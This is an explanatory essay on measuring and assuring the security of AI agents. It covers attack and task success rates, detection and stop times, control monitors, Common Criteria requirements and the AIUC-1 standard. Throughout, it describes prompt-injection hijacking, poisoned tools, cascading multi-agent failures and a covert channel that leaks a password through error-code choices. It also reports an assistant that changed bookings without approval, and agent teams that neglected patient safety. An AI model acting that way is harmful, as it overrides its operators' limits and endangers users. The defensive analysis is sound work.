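A hostile bug report, a backdoored model and a malicious tool server can all lead to the same harm, such as a stolen password. To compare these attacks, the maintenance team writes a statement of loss for each one, describing what the agent does, how far the harm spreads before someone stops it, and what nobody can undo. For example, the team might replace "An attacker poisons the agent's memory", which describes only a method, with "A false note leads the agent to install a harmful package, which copies eight passwords to an outside server. Staff notice after a day and replace seven of the passwords within an hour. They cannot recover the source code the attacker downloaded."

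The team gets such figures from tests and drills. Some of them measure the agent's robustness, and others measure its controllability.

### Task success and attack success

Suppose the maintenance agent fixes 90 of 100 reported bugs. The team then adds a hostile instruction to each report and runs all 100 again, with these invented results:

| What the agent does | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and ignores the attacker | 68 |
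| Fixes the bug and also obeys the attacker | 6 |
| Obeys the attacker and leaves the bug | 4 |
| Neither fixes the bug nor obeys the attacker | 22 |

Task success falls from 90% to 74%, and the attack success rate is 10%. The team needs all three figures. An agent that refused every report would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. If the team measured only task success, it would count as successes the six runs in which the agent both repaired the bug and carried out the attacker's task, and an engineer who saw the repaired bug would have little reason to look further.

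Only 10 runs failed without the attack, so at least 12 of the 22 failures in the last row are new. The hostile text disrupted the agent even though the attacker did not get what they asked for. That disruption would be enough for an attacker who only wanted a security hole to stay open, so the attack success rate depends on which goal the testers chose.

### Time to detect, time to stop and what remains

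ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to a controller (a person or another external agent) well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Time to detect tests the first condition, and time to stop tests the second. The maintenance team needs two further measures because an attacker can keep using a stolen password after the agent has stopped, and stopping the agent does not undo its work.

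| Measure | What to record in a drill | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person or monitor recognises it | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Time to stop | From detection until the last action by the agent or anything it started | The screen may show "stopped" while a queued job still runs |
| Share of credentials revoked | Credentials that no longer work, out of all those the agent could reach | One remaining deployment key may matter more than nine others |
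| Share of actions reversible | Actions that staff have actually undone, out of all the agent took | Restoring a file does not make a leaked secret private again |

The number of actions a compromised agent completes depends on its speed and on both times:

actions completed = actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to stop)

If an agent takes 2 actions a second, and staff need 60 seconds to detect it and another 10 to stop it, it completes 2 × 70 = 140 actions. A stop button that worked instantly would only reduce the total to 120, while a limit of one action every five seconds would reduce it to 14. If staff can reverse 80% of the actions, 28 of the 140 do permanent harm, or about 3 of the 14.

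Requiring a stop button for the agent is a weak safeguard unless there are also limits on how fast the agent can act and on actions that can't be undone. The team should limit recipients, records and money as well as calls, because one call to an email tool can reach 10,000 people and one deployment can reach every customer.

The average detection time can also mislead. If staff notice the problem after 20 seconds in nine drills and after seven minutes in the tenth, the average is 60 seconds, but in the slow drill the agent completes 860 actions before it stops. The team should plan for the slow case, particularly if an attacker can influence which case occurs.

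In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that. Intervening quickly would have been little help, because the removal took only one action. For the same reason, a limit on the number of actions would not have prevented it, but a rule against changing other customers' bookings would have.

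### Stopping an agent that may not cooperate

ISO/IEC treats the means of control as a separate system from the AI. The controller acts through "control points", which may be functions, physical switches or parts that receive signals. For the maintenance agent, these could include the harness, the service that issues its credentials and the filter on its network connections. A stop message that the model has to read and follow is a poor control point, because hostile text in the same prompt can prevent the model from following it.

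ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Ordinary problems, such as a broken network link or a shortage of computing resources, can cause it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The maintenance team is more likely to face the ordinary problems, so it should run at least one drill while the build machine is overloaded.

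Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown. THE Journal reported this in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), and added that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the document to guide model development from 2027 onward. The rule states what Microsoft wants, but it is not evidence of how any model behaves. In the example, even a model that always obeyed the rule would complete 120 actions before anyone asked it to stop.

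### The procurement agent

Detection is often the longest part of the delay, and a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies shows one reason why. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every action.

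A procurement agent's robustness figures could look excellent throughout an attack. The agent still processes genuine purchases, so its task success need not fall. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour may not flag the agent for approving payments, because that is its job. The log correctly records which identity acted but not whose instruction led to the action.

Suppose the agent approves 20 payments a day, one in a hundred is fraudulent, and the accounts department discovers the fraud when it reconciles its books after 30 days. By then the attacker has received six payments. Cutting the time it takes to stop the agent from ten minutes to ten seconds would make almost no difference. Comparing each payment with an independent purchase order on the same day might prevent all but the first.

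The partner agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation again at each request. That would help if someone had withdrawn the agent's permissions since deployment, but a check limited to whether the procurement agent may approve payments would still pass. The organisation also needs rules for the payments themselves, such as holding any payment to a new bank account. For investigations, it needs a shared reference number that links each payment to the request and tool result before it. OWASP warns that agents often work across several systems whose logs have no such number, so investigators cannot trace an action from one system to the next.

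If the agent uses one identity for everything, revoking its credentials stops the fraud but also halts every purchase and may disrupt other agents that depend on it. ISO/IEC includes such side effects in the "cost of control". When the side effects are serious, staff may hesitate and take longer to stop the agent. If the agent had separate credentials for payments and email, they could suspend payments and still answer suppliers.

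### Why approval fails

ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Human approval works badly when an agent acts quickly. If an agent takes two actions a second and 5% of them need approval, a reviewer receives six requests a minute and has ten seconds for each. If one request in a thousand is harmful, harmful requests will arrive nearly three hours apart on average. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time, so nothing in the daily work would reveal the habit. Gekker and colleagues expect this rubber-stamping. The team could measure it by planting harmful requests and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

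An alert reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the description. In the procurement case, the request might read "Routine invoice from an existing supplier, £8,400, matches the contract". That could all be true but omit that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday. Ordinary code should therefore take the account number from the payment itself and display it beside the number last used.

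AI review is not subject to fatigue, and the partner agencies recommend several forms of it: a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy, redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. These checks can catch random mistakes, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent is probably vulnerable to the same planted instructions. If it reads only the agent's summary, it also has the same problem as the human reviewer. A reviewer is more useful if it runs on a different model and sees the proposed action and the user's original request, but not the outside text. Different models may still share weaknesses, so the team has to test the pair together.

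### Failures that spread through a team

Organisations often divide work among several agents, so one agent's error can become another's input. OWASP gives the example of a logistics network in which an attacker compromises the agent that reports stock at one warehouse. The compromised agent reports that a critical component is nearly gone when the shelves are full. A planning agent acts on the report and orders other warehouses to send their own stock, which creates real shortages elsewhere without setting off any traditional security alarm.

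Only the reporting agent is compromised. The other agents follow their instructions correctly, so testing each of them separately would find nothing wrong. Stopping the reporting agent does not recall the lorries already sent out. For a team of agents, the time to stop should therefore be measured until the last agent stops acting on the false information, and the count of actions should include every action the other agents took because of it.

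A cascade can also start without an attacker. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a small flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and hand unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. In this weakened state, one agent selects a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to other agents. Because the scenario starts as an accident and becomes a security breach, a team that lists reliability and security risks separately would probably have half of it on each list.

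### When nobody checks the whole

Teams can also do worse than a single agent even when every member is cooperative and nobody attacks them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders. All agents in a team ran on the same model. The paper tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

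In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, patients died if the program missed their sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the lowest possible average was (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

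Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from tests of a single agent.

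Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

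That is good evidence that the behaviours matter, but it does not prove that they cause the gap. The model that read the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried to close the gap:

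| Change to the team | Result in the two software tasks |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Helped somewhat in the sepsis task with two models; unreliable overall |
| Review by a partner, by other coders or by the manager | Unreliable, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system |
| Safety document written by the manager | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | Helped more, but unevenly across models |
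| Safety lead and safety document together | Most reliable; closed the gap only partly for Opus 4.6 in the recommender task |

The failure of review is relevant to the case for AI reviewers. Every reviewer ran on the same model as the coders, so the study cannot show how much of the failure came from errors that reviewers and coders shared.

If the maintenance company divides its agent's work among several copies, it should make one copy responsible for testing the finished product and let it fix the problems it finds. However, a safety lead that can change any file would be the most valuable agent to hijack. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments did not test this risk because they included no attackers. They also tested only Claude models. In ten further tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the other models.

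### Ranking the scenarios

The maintenance team now has more scenarios than it can deal with at once. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. The team might rate three of its scenarios like this:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile report leads the agent to close a genuine bug report | High | Low | Staff can reopen the report |
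| The agent sends a repository password to an outsider | Medium | High | Staff can replace the password but cannot recover copied code |
| The agent deploys a harmful release to every customer | Low | High | Staff can restore the old version but perhaps not customers' data |

Reversibility affects the choice of safeguard as well as the order. A weekly check may be enough for the closed bug report, but the team needs a safeguard that acts before the agent sends the password, because detecting it afterwards is too late.

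Some teams prefer a numerical score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, introduced the current version of OWASP's system for agents in March. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an amount for the agent's powers:

- added risk = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
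- final score = (CVSS score + added risk) × mitigation factor

The assessor gives a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of several factors, including autonomy, the reach of the agent's tools, memory that lasts between sessions and interaction with other agents. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if nobody knows of one. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

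In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, a hostile message passes through a customer-facing agent and puts the agents behind it into error states. The CVSS score is 7.1, the factors add up to 8, and the added risk is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 2.25. The final score is 9.4 (critical) without safeguards and would be 6.3 (medium) with strong ones.

Reversibility is not among the ten factors, so an agent that deletes backed-up files could receive the same added risk as one that deletes files with no backup. The mitigation factor is also crude. If an assessor judges the safeguards to be strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, a value OWASP describes as provisional. Even the maximum score then drops to 6.7, so that single judgement moves every critical finding to medium. The multiplier for unknown attacks halves the added risk, but an attack may be unknown only because nobody has looked for it.

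OWASP warns that the scores only show order. The gap between 5 and 6 may differ from the gap between 9 and 10, so an average of several scores has no meaning. OWASP also advises teams to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, because both are critical.

### Likelihood when the attacker can try again

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula used for meeting a backdoor's trigger in testing. At 1% per attempt, this probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% at the 100th. If the company could limit each attacker to five bug reports, the probability would be about 5%, but an attacker who can register new names can get around that limit.

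The formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the 1% is an average over many hostile texts, of which one in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same randomly chosen text 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different texts has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The team should therefore record with each likelihood the number of attempts assumed and whether the attacker in the test could change the text between attempts.

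## Turning a scenario into assurance requirements

The maintenance team rated the leak of a repository password as medium in likelihood and high in impact. It now has to write down what the system must do about the leak and what evidence would convince a sceptic that the system does it. Security evaluators have long followed a procedure for this step set out in the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for judging the security of IT products, also published as ISO/IEC 15408. An accredited laboratory checks a product against a written set of claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how these evaluations go wrong.

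### From threat to requirement

The derivation has five steps:

1. **Define the problem.** The author lists the threats, the organisation's own security rules, and the assumptions about the environment in which the product will run. A threat is an adverse action by a "threat agent" on an asset. The threat agent may be a person, a program or even an accident.
2. **Set objectives.** These describe the solution briefly in plain language. Some apply to the product and others to its environment, such as the company's network or the training of its staff.
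3. **Write functional requirements.** The author translates the product's objectives into a standard vocabulary that is precise enough to test.
4. **Choose assurance requirements.** These state how evaluators will establish that the product meets its functional requirements.
5. **Write the rationale.** The author shows which objective answers which threat and which requirement delivers which objective, and argues that together they are enough.

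The rationale must show that every threat has at least one objective, and that every objective traces back to a threat, a rule or an assumption. It must also show that each of the product's objectives has at least one functional requirement, and that each functional requirement traces back to an objective. An author may counter a threat by removing it, diminishing it by making the attack harder, or mitigating its effects, for example with backups or quick detection.

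The security problem, as the author defined it, counts as solved if the product meets all its requirements and the environment does what is required of it. The Common Criteria treat that definition as "axiomatic", so the evaluation doesn't check how the author arrived at the list of threats. Scandariato's students found on average about a third of the threats in STRIDE's catalogue, so even requirements derived flawlessly from their lists would have left most of those threats unaddressed.

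### What suits an agent and what does not

Much of this applies to AI agents. A threat agent can be a program or an accident, so the team can list its own AI agent as a source of harm without changing the method. The rule on assumptions is even more useful. An author may make assumptions about the environment but never about the product's behaviour, which the evaluation exists to check. If the model is part of the product, the team cannot assume that the model will ignore planted instructions.

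This rule has a loophole, however. When evaluators cannot get evidence about a third-party component, the author places it in the environment, with the objective that it "works as intended". This applies to a rented model, because its developer is unlikely to hand over the weights and training records. The team could then follow the standard correctly and still assume that the hijacking it was worried about won't happen. The team should keep the model inside the boundary and treat it as untrusted.

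Frequent change is harder to accommodate, because a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Patel, who evaluated network and server products at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, writes that evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A product with weekly releases will therefore have changed before it is certified. An agent's model, tool descriptions and memory can all change within a week.

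Probabilistic behaviour is also a problem. Evaluators typically work through a list. If a product claims to support twelve encryption methods, the evaluator offers the methods one at a time and sees which ones the product accepts. A model's possible responses to a bug report cannot be listed, and the same report may fail 39 times and succeed on the 40th. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for a machine-learning component should assert.

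ISO/IEC is working on this. The current edition of its general model, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May and mainly updates terminology and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC is also drafting a companion standard, 26160, with notes on applying the assurance requirements to AI and a class of functional requirements for AI. In March the standard's user forum, CCUF (2026), listed AI as a possible subject for a new technical group. A talk in October, ICC Conference's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), proposed evaluating machine-learning systems through ordinary penetration testing of the assets around the model, instead of concentrating on attacks against the model.

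Until that work is finished, the maintenance team can use the derivation method without the certificate. Applying it takes little more time than writing the tables.

### A template for one requirement

In this scenario, a stranger files a bug report with planted text. While searching the repository, the agent finds a password that an engineer left in a settings file and sends it to an address the stranger controls. The right-hand column below fills in the template for one requirement, which limits where data can go once the agent has been hijacked.

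| Field | What the team writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario addressed | Its number and a one-line summary | L1: a planted bug report makes the agent send a repository password to an outsider |
| Property protected | What must stay true, whichever safeguard the team uses | Secrets on the build machine do not reach anyone outside the company |
| System boundary | The parts that the claim covers | The harness, the build machine, its network filter and every program the agent starts |
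| Adversary's assumed access | What they can read, write and repeat | They can file unlimited reports, read the agent's replies and know the filter's rules, but cannot change the filter |
| Measurable limit | A number or rule that a test could show to be broken | No connection to an unlisted host in any test |
| Evidence | The tests and records that must exist | The filter's log, and the log of an outside server that the tester tries to reach |
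| Tester's independence | Who tests, and how they relate to the designers | Someone who did not design the filter and does not report to the person who did |
| Events that reopen it | Changes after which the old evidence no longer counts | A new listed host, tool or program; a change to the filter; an unexplained connection |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* offers four candidates for the "property protected" field:

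- **Task alignment:** the agent pursues only objectives that someone has authorised.
- **Action alignment:** each action serves those objectives.
- **Source authorization:** the agent carries out commands only from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** information does not cross privilege boundaries.

The leak violates at least the last three. The team chose data isolation for this requirement because ordinary code can check where data goes much more easily than it can check why the agent sent it. Data isolation can also hold after the other properties have failed.

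Teams most often neglect the last field of the template. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that ties each piece of evidence to a stated deployment, test suite and distribution of inputs, and never transfers it to another deployment. By that standard, if a test copy of an agent has three tools and the deployed agent has four, a clean result from the copy is not evidence about the deployed agent.

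Somebody also has to notice that a reopening event has occurred. Patel describes how administrators gradually take certified products out of their certified configuration, for instance by leaving a troubleshooting setting on, and nothing alerts them. His preferred remedy is a command that reports whether the product is still in the configuration the evaluators examined. The maintenance agent's harness could make a similar check before each job by comparing the model version, tool definitions, permissions and filter rules with a record of the last test. This check would miss a change to a rented model if the provider kept the same version name.

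### The leak worked through

The team makes three assumptions about the environment. The build machine can connect outside the company only through the network filter. The internal package store, which the agent needs for its repairs, does not forward requests to the internet. The repository service rejects a password as soon as staff revoke it.

The team then sets four objectives: keep secrets away from the agent, prevent leaks, detect any that occur, and make leaked secrets useless to whoever has them. The figures in the requirements are illustrative.

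| Objective | Functional requirement | Assurance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | In any job that has read outside text, nothing the agent can open contains a working password or key | An independent tester hides 50 dummy passwords of different kinds where engineers might leave real ones, then searches everything the agent can open. Finding one is a failure. Repeat monthly and whenever the agent gains a new source of data |
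| Containment | The build machine connects only to the package store, the tool server and the company's website. The tool server receives only error codes from a fixed list, at most five per job. Public replies use fixed wording | An independent tester replaces the model with a script that tries every tool and program on the machine. Nothing may reach the tester's outside server, and the log must name the rule behind each refusal. Repeat after any change to the filter, hosts or tools |
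| Detection | The staff on call receive an alert within 60 seconds of any refused connection, or of any login to the repository from outside the company | Someone outside the on-call team runs 20 unannounced drills, some at night and some under heavy load. The slowest alert must meet the limit. Repeat after any change to monitoring or staffing |
| Recovery | Within 15 minutes of an alert, the leaked password works nowhere, every job that read the report has stopped, and no note from it remains in memory | In a quarterly exercise, an independent tester tries the old password on every service that accepted it, and searches memory and queued jobs for the report's text. Repeat when a new service accepts the password |

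In Common Criteria terms, prevention removes the threat, containment diminishes it, and detection and recovery mitigate it. The rationale must also explain why the team needs all four. Engineers will sometimes save a password in a form that nobody thought to look for, so prevention will occasionally fail. Containment then has to hold regardless of what the agent tries. If containment also fails, the outsider still has to log in to use the password, which triggers an alert.

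Writing the rationale also shows what the requirements don't cover. An outsider who logs in has up to 16 minutes before the password stops working, enough to copy 9.6 gigabytes at 10 megabytes a second. That is probably all the source code. Detection and recovery therefore protect later releases but not the secrecy of the code. If the company cares about secrecy, it must also require the repository to refuse all logins from outside. Otherwise, it should record theft of the code as a residual risk and name the person who accepted it.

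The containment test leaves out the model on purpose. If testers used the real agent and no data escaped, they would not know whether the filter had worked or the model had not acted on the planted text in that run. Patel had the same problem with conventional products. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed but not why. The log must therefore record which rule caused each refusal.

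### Limits on behaviour and limits on effects

Suppose the team had instead written a single requirement: "The agent resists injection in 99% of tests." This is a limit on behaviour, and the 99% figure, like any attack success rate, depends on how the testers attack. Even if the figure held in practice, 1,000 hostile reports would cause about ten leaks.

"No outbound connection except to listed hosts" is a limit on effects. A single forbidden connection shows that the system breaks it. The limit does not depend on the wording of the attack or on the model, so the team can install a new model without repeating the test if nothing else changes. The team can also test the limit with a script that is far more hostile than any real agent is likely to be.

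Limits on effects cannot fully replace limits on behaviour, because some harm comes from the kinds of action the agent has to be able to take. The agent has to be able to edit code, for example, and one edit could remove the limit on wrong passwords. No simple rule separates good edits from bad ones across the whole product, so the team also needs a limit on how the agent behaves under attack, such as "An independent attacker who knows the safeguards and has 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios gets a harmful change past the agent and its reviewer in no more than two scenarios."

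Where the team can choose, it should apply absolute limits to effects and use behavioural rates to judge how much it will have to rely on the other safeguards.

### Effects written as rules that a program can check

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, give limits on effects a mathematical form. Their main example is an agent that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent has to be able to attack, but only the right targets. A contract sets out the limits in five clauses, and a program called a monitor checks each action against them before it happens. A similar contract for the maintenance agent's network connections might look like this:

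| Clause | Security firm's agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Subdomains of the client's domain | The package store, the tool server and the company's website |
| Allowed actions | Web requests of the types GET and HEAD, which normally only read | Downloads, error lookups and replies to bug reports |
| Forbidden actions, which override the allowed ones | Opening files or starting programs | Uploads to the package store |
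| Budget | 10,000 requests | Five error lookups per job |
| Disclosure | Reports of weaknesses go only to the operator's dashboard | Error codes go only to the tool server |

The monitor permits an action only if it satisfies all five clauses. For the budget, it checks that:

cost of the proposed action + total cost of all earlier actions ≤ budget

In the example, the agent makes three permitted requests, and the third page redirects it to another company's domain. The monitor blocks the agent when it tries to follow the redirect. It also blocks a POST request, which would send data to the client's login page. Finally, a hidden instruction on one of the client's pages leads the agent to try to send its findings to an attacker's site. The monitor blocks this because the site is out of scope, so it doesn't need to recognise the instruction as an attack.

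David and colleagues prove that the actions a monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The monitor's record starts empty, so it breaks no rule. The monitor adds an action only if it satisfies every clause given what is already in the record, so the record never breaks a rule. They checked the core of the theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result holds even for a hijacked or backdoored model, because the proof relies on no assumptions about the model.

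They also prove that a stricter contract implies a looser one if it keeps or tightens every clause and counts costs and disclosures in the same way. A company could therefore write one contract for all its agents and let each team tighten it, without checking every version against the company's rules from scratch.

The proof does make assumptions about everything around the model, and each has to hold in the real system:

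- The monitor works correctly and nobody can tamper with it.
- Every action of the kinds the contract covers reaches the monitor before it happens, and a refused action cannot happen anyway.
- The software that describes actions to the monitor describes them correctly.
- That description includes every disclosure that the contract is supposed to control.

These requirements are harder to satisfy than they look. An operating-system filter can detect which computer the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce a rule about request types, the monitor must run where the request is still readable, such as in the tool itself or in a proxy. If a tool bypasses the monitor, the proof no longer applies. The team also can't rely on approving tools in advance, because no program can decide, for every possible tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden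 action.

The guarantee does not cover the contents of permitted messages or signals hidden in their timing. For example, if the maintenance agent looks up errors from a fixed list of 1,024 codes, its choice of code can carry 10 bits of information per lookup. A random password of 20 letters and digits holds about 119 bits, so a hijacked agent could leak it to the tool server's operator in 12 lookups, each of which satisfies the disclosure clause. A budget of five lookups per job would only spread the leak over three jobs. Replacing the password after every job would make the leaked fragments useless.

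The monitor also enforces a contract exactly as written, even if it is written badly. David and colleagues developed the theory without testing a monitor on a working agent, and they leave open how much useful work an agent can still do under a strict contract. The proof is best read as a list of what the team must check. The team then needs evidence about a much smaller amount of ordinary software, rather than about the model, which nobody can test exhaustively.

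### Common errors

Teams can find two kinds of error by following the links between scenarios and requirements in each direction. Starting from the requirements, they may find one that no scenario explains, such as "The agent must restart every night". Perhaps somebody copied it from another project, in which case it costs money and protects nothing. But it may also address a threat that nobody wrote down, such as planted text building up in a long-running process, so the team should find out why it was added before deleting it. Schneider worries about the opposite mistake, in which a later clean-up removes a useful safeguard because no published standard requires it. To preserve the reason for each safeguard, he records the step in the attack tree that it blocks.

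A scenario may have no requirement if somebody with the authority to accept the risk has done so in writing. A scenario whose requirement does too little is harder to notice. If the team had linked the leak only to the 60-second alert, the table would have no gaps, but the password would still get out. The team needs the written argument to judge whether the response is enough, because a link shows only that somebody considered the threat.

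Another common error is to require a safeguard instead of the property it protects. "The system shall use a prompt-injection filter" is satisfied once the filter is installed, even if it stops nothing. Under the Common Criteria, reusable sets of requirements must be independent of any particular technical solution, which guards against this error. Stating the property also lets the team replace a weak filter with a better safeguard without rewriting the requirement.

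Leaving assumptions unchecked is probably the most dangerous error, because the result looks like finished work. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators treat assumptions about the environment as true and do not test them. Patel describes products that rely on the customer's own systems for functions such as checking users' identities. Each of these assumptions may be reasonable, but enough of them can leave evaluators with little to examine. Patel does not say how often this happens.

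The July break-in at Hugging Face shows the damage that can follow when an assumption of this kind fails, because OpenAI's sandboxes were isolated only as long as agents could not reach the internet through the package store. The maintenance team makes the same assumption about its own store, so it should make someone responsible for the assumption and decide how and when to test it. Once a month, someone could try to reach an outside server through the store, then restart the store and try again. The second attempt matters because Patel also warns that some products lose their secure settings at the first reboot.

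## What published standards require and leave out

The maintenance team derived its requirements from its own scenarios, but customers, insurers and regulators may also expect it to meet requirements set by others. Some are law and others are voluntary. AIUC-1, the standard the team came across while checking suppliers, also offers certification.

### AIUC-1 and the OWASP crosswalk

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. arc42's *AIUC-1* compares the standard's role to that of SOC 2, a type of audit report that business customers often request from companies that handle their data.

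OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk published in May, matches OWASP's ten agentic risks to requirements in the standard of the same name. Teams can start from either a risk or a requirement and look up the related entries. Primary mappings link a risk to the requirements that address it directly, and secondary mappings link it to those that give indirect support.

The crosswalk warns that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". Suppose the maintenance team starts with agent goal hijack. The most relevant part of AIUC-1 is its requirement for adversarial testing, and the natural evidence is a tester's report. If the tester typed 200 well-known injections into a chat window, the report would be relevant, but it would show little about how the agent would handle a stranger who plants text in a log file and revises it after each failure.

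The threat of tool misuse leads to the requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls. The evidence could be the configuration that sets these restrictions and the test results for each tool. For the maintenance agent, this evidence might show that it can deploy only code that an engineer has approved. An auditor could reasonably accept that, but a registered user could still persuade the agent to remove the limit on wrong password attempts, because the agent is permitted to use its tools to edit the login code.

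In both cases the match omits two of the fields in the team's requirement template: the adversary's assumed access and the measurable limit. A general crosswalk could not supply them, because they depend on where the agent runs and who can reach it.

### The eight gaps

OWASP also identified eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. This table lists the five kinds of control that OWASP's summary highlights, and the last column shows how each applies to the maintenance agent.

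| Area | What it involves | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Credentials that belong to one agent and that staff can withdraw separately | Staff cannot shut out one hijacked copy without stopping all of them |
| Runtime containment | Limits and shutdown that work while the agent is running | Staff stop the agent, but a deployment it had queued still goes ahead |
| Architectural monitoring | Monitoring of the connections between components as well as the components themselves | A wrong diagnosis spreads through several copies, each of which looks normal |
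| Supply-chain attestation | Signed proof of where a component came from and how its publisher built it | The agent installs a package that somebody substituted after the review |
| Schema controls | Fixed formats for messages and tool inputs | A note from one copy contains free text that redirects another |

Several of these gaps matter most for insecure communication between agents and for cascading failures, which tests of individual agents can miss. A certified product may still have a safeguard that the standard leaves out, but the auditor did not have to look for it, so the buyer has to ask whether it is there.

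AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a list of gaps from May can go out of date quickly. A buyer should find out which release the auditor used and whether it has a requirement for each gap that matters to them, then check that the supplier's Statement of Applicability includes those requirements. If AIUC closes a gap in a later release, a supplier certified under an earlier one may not have to address it until its next audit.

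### Who earns money from certification

arc42 warns that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative run by a single small company. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and the standard helps it to decide which risks to cover. That gives it a reason to want requirements that predict losses, since weak ones would cost it money in claims. But it also benefits when many suppliers seek certificates, and suppliers prefer a standard they can pass.

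Other organisations now have a stake in its success:

- **Auditors** sell the assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an explanation of AIUC-1 by Schellman, an accredited auditor, which argues that older frameworks predate the widespread use of agents.
- **The Cloud Security Alliance** runs the STAR Registry, where providers of cloud and AI services document their security. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reported in July that certified companies can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries.
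- **Accountants** may gain a new line of work. In October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

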